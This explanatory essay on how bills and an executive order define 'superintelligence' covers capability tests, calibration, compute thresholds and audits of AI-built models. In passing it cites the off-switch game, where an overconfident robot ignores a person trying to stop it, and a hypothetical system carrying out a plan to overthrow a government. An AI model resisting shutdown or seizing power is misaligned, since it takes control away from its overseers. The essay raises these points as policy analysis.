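A calculator is better than any person at arithmetic, but it fails all six tests. It fails the ones that compare a system with people because it is too narrow. The order excludes it because it follows fixed rules and doesn't build a model of anything it perceives.

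A chess engine is a closer case under the order. Its objective is to win, the board is a virtual environment, and it recommends moves. A modern engine that learned to evaluate positions from millions of games very probably meets the statute's requirement of a model, but an old one that counts pieces by a programmer's rules might not. Playing strength doesn't matter, so an engine that loses to beginners could count as "Super Intelligence" even though the calculator does not.

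Frontier models are hard to classify under the Sanders-Casar bill. Under the early wording, a prosecutor could cite GPT-5's full marks for reading, writing and mathematics on the ten-ability scorecard, while a defence lawyer could cite its zero for memory storage. GPT-5 is an older model, and newer ones are stronger, which helps the prosecutor, but neither side could cite an official list of domains. When the bill appeared, Roll Call still described superintelligence as theoretical, which fits the later wording better than the early wording.

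### Awareness of limits

None of the definitions in the table mentions calibration, abstention or any other way of recognising the limits of knowledge. The statute covers systems that make predictions, whether or not they give accurate estimates of uncertainty. Suleyman described the AI he wanted as carefully calibrated, but he was writing about keeping a system within bounds, not matching its confidence to its accuracy.

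The definitions cover systems that respond very differently when they lack an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 often guesses, while Gemini 4 Carbon usually declines to answer, but both count as "Super Intelligence" under Trump's order.

Amanda Caswell warns in the Tom's Guide article that the label suggests to users that a chatbot knows better than they do, so they may check its answers less carefully. She argues that people need specific information about where a product makes mistakes. They need it most with a system that guesses when it doesn't know, because it gives no warning.

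It would be a mistake for a ban to include awareness of limits in its definition of superintelligence. If Congress banned only systems that exceed people across most domains and also know the limits of their knowledge, a developer could make a system legal by making it overconfident. In the off-switch game, an overconfident robot was the one that ignored a person trying to stop it, so the law would exempt the more dangerous machine.

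The second Sanders-Casar test may already slightly favour systems with poor self-knowledge. A plan to overthrow a government has many steps, and a system that can't tell which of them are likely to fail will probably carry it out badly. Judging its own uncertainty better would make the system more capable, and so more likely to fall under the ban, but it might also make the system safer by making it more willing to accept correction.

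Requiring calibration as a condition of approval makes more sense. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the new department could require an advanced model to meet a calibration standard before release. The outside evaluators in the White House accord could run a similar test, although the controls that Arnold & Porter list cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and alignment, but not calibration.

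### What a legal definition should measure

A broad label such as the order's has practical advantages. Agencies already use the statutory definition, so they don't have to test a system before deciding what to call it. Rules written for all AI also apply to modest programs that can do harm, such as a hiring program that is no cleverer than a human recruiter but rejects applicants unfairly.

These are good reasons for having a broad legal category, but not for calling it "Super Intelligence". The old name worked just as well and left "superintelligence" available for something rarer. Most people won't read the definition in a bill, so if "superintelligence" includes spam filters, voters who hear about a proposal to ban it may think the ban would cover their email.

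A test of what a system can do comes closer to what worries supporters of a ban. It excludes the spam filter, and a developer can't avoid it by finding a cheaper way to train the same system. It also lets a regulator check more than a company's description of its own product.

Someone has to choose the tests, and small choices can decide the result. If there are 20 domains, a system has to exceed people in at least 11 to exceed them in most. For a system that clearly exceeds people in 9, two disputed domains could therefore determine whether an engineer had committed a crime. The result would also depend on how the regulator divided the domains.

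A ban on developing superintelligence is also difficult to time, because it should stop a company before it has built one, but nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. Sanders and Casar partly address this by requiring plans in advance and banning precursor characteristics. A regulator would still have to predict from a plan what the finished system could do, which developers themselves often can't. Casar opposes leaving the judgement to companies, arguing that no other industry sets safety limits by its own tolerance for risk.

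A compute threshold avoids the problem of timing, because a developer can estimate the amount of computing before training begins. For a typical language model, the estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to improve. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If a law applied above 10²⁶, the developer would know that this model was covered before buying the electricity.

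But the number of operations used to build a model doesn't measure what it can do. If improved methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, an equally able model would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, far below the threshold. A developer could also improve a model under the limit by giving it tools or more time to think, and the formula counts neither.

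Computing power is an even worse guide to whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge. A computing threshold would probably pick out many of the models with the broadest knowledge, but it wouldn't show which of them guess when they don't know the answer.

A compute threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which models to test than which to ban. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some testing, whereas a ban could keep a useful product off the market or lead to a prison sentence. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses its threshold roughly this way. Regulators would still need to lower the threshold as training became more efficient, and to test smaller models that showed unexpected abilities.

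Congress could also regulate specific activities without defining superintelligence. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Good's intelligence explosion would begin with that activity, and inspectors could look for it in company records.
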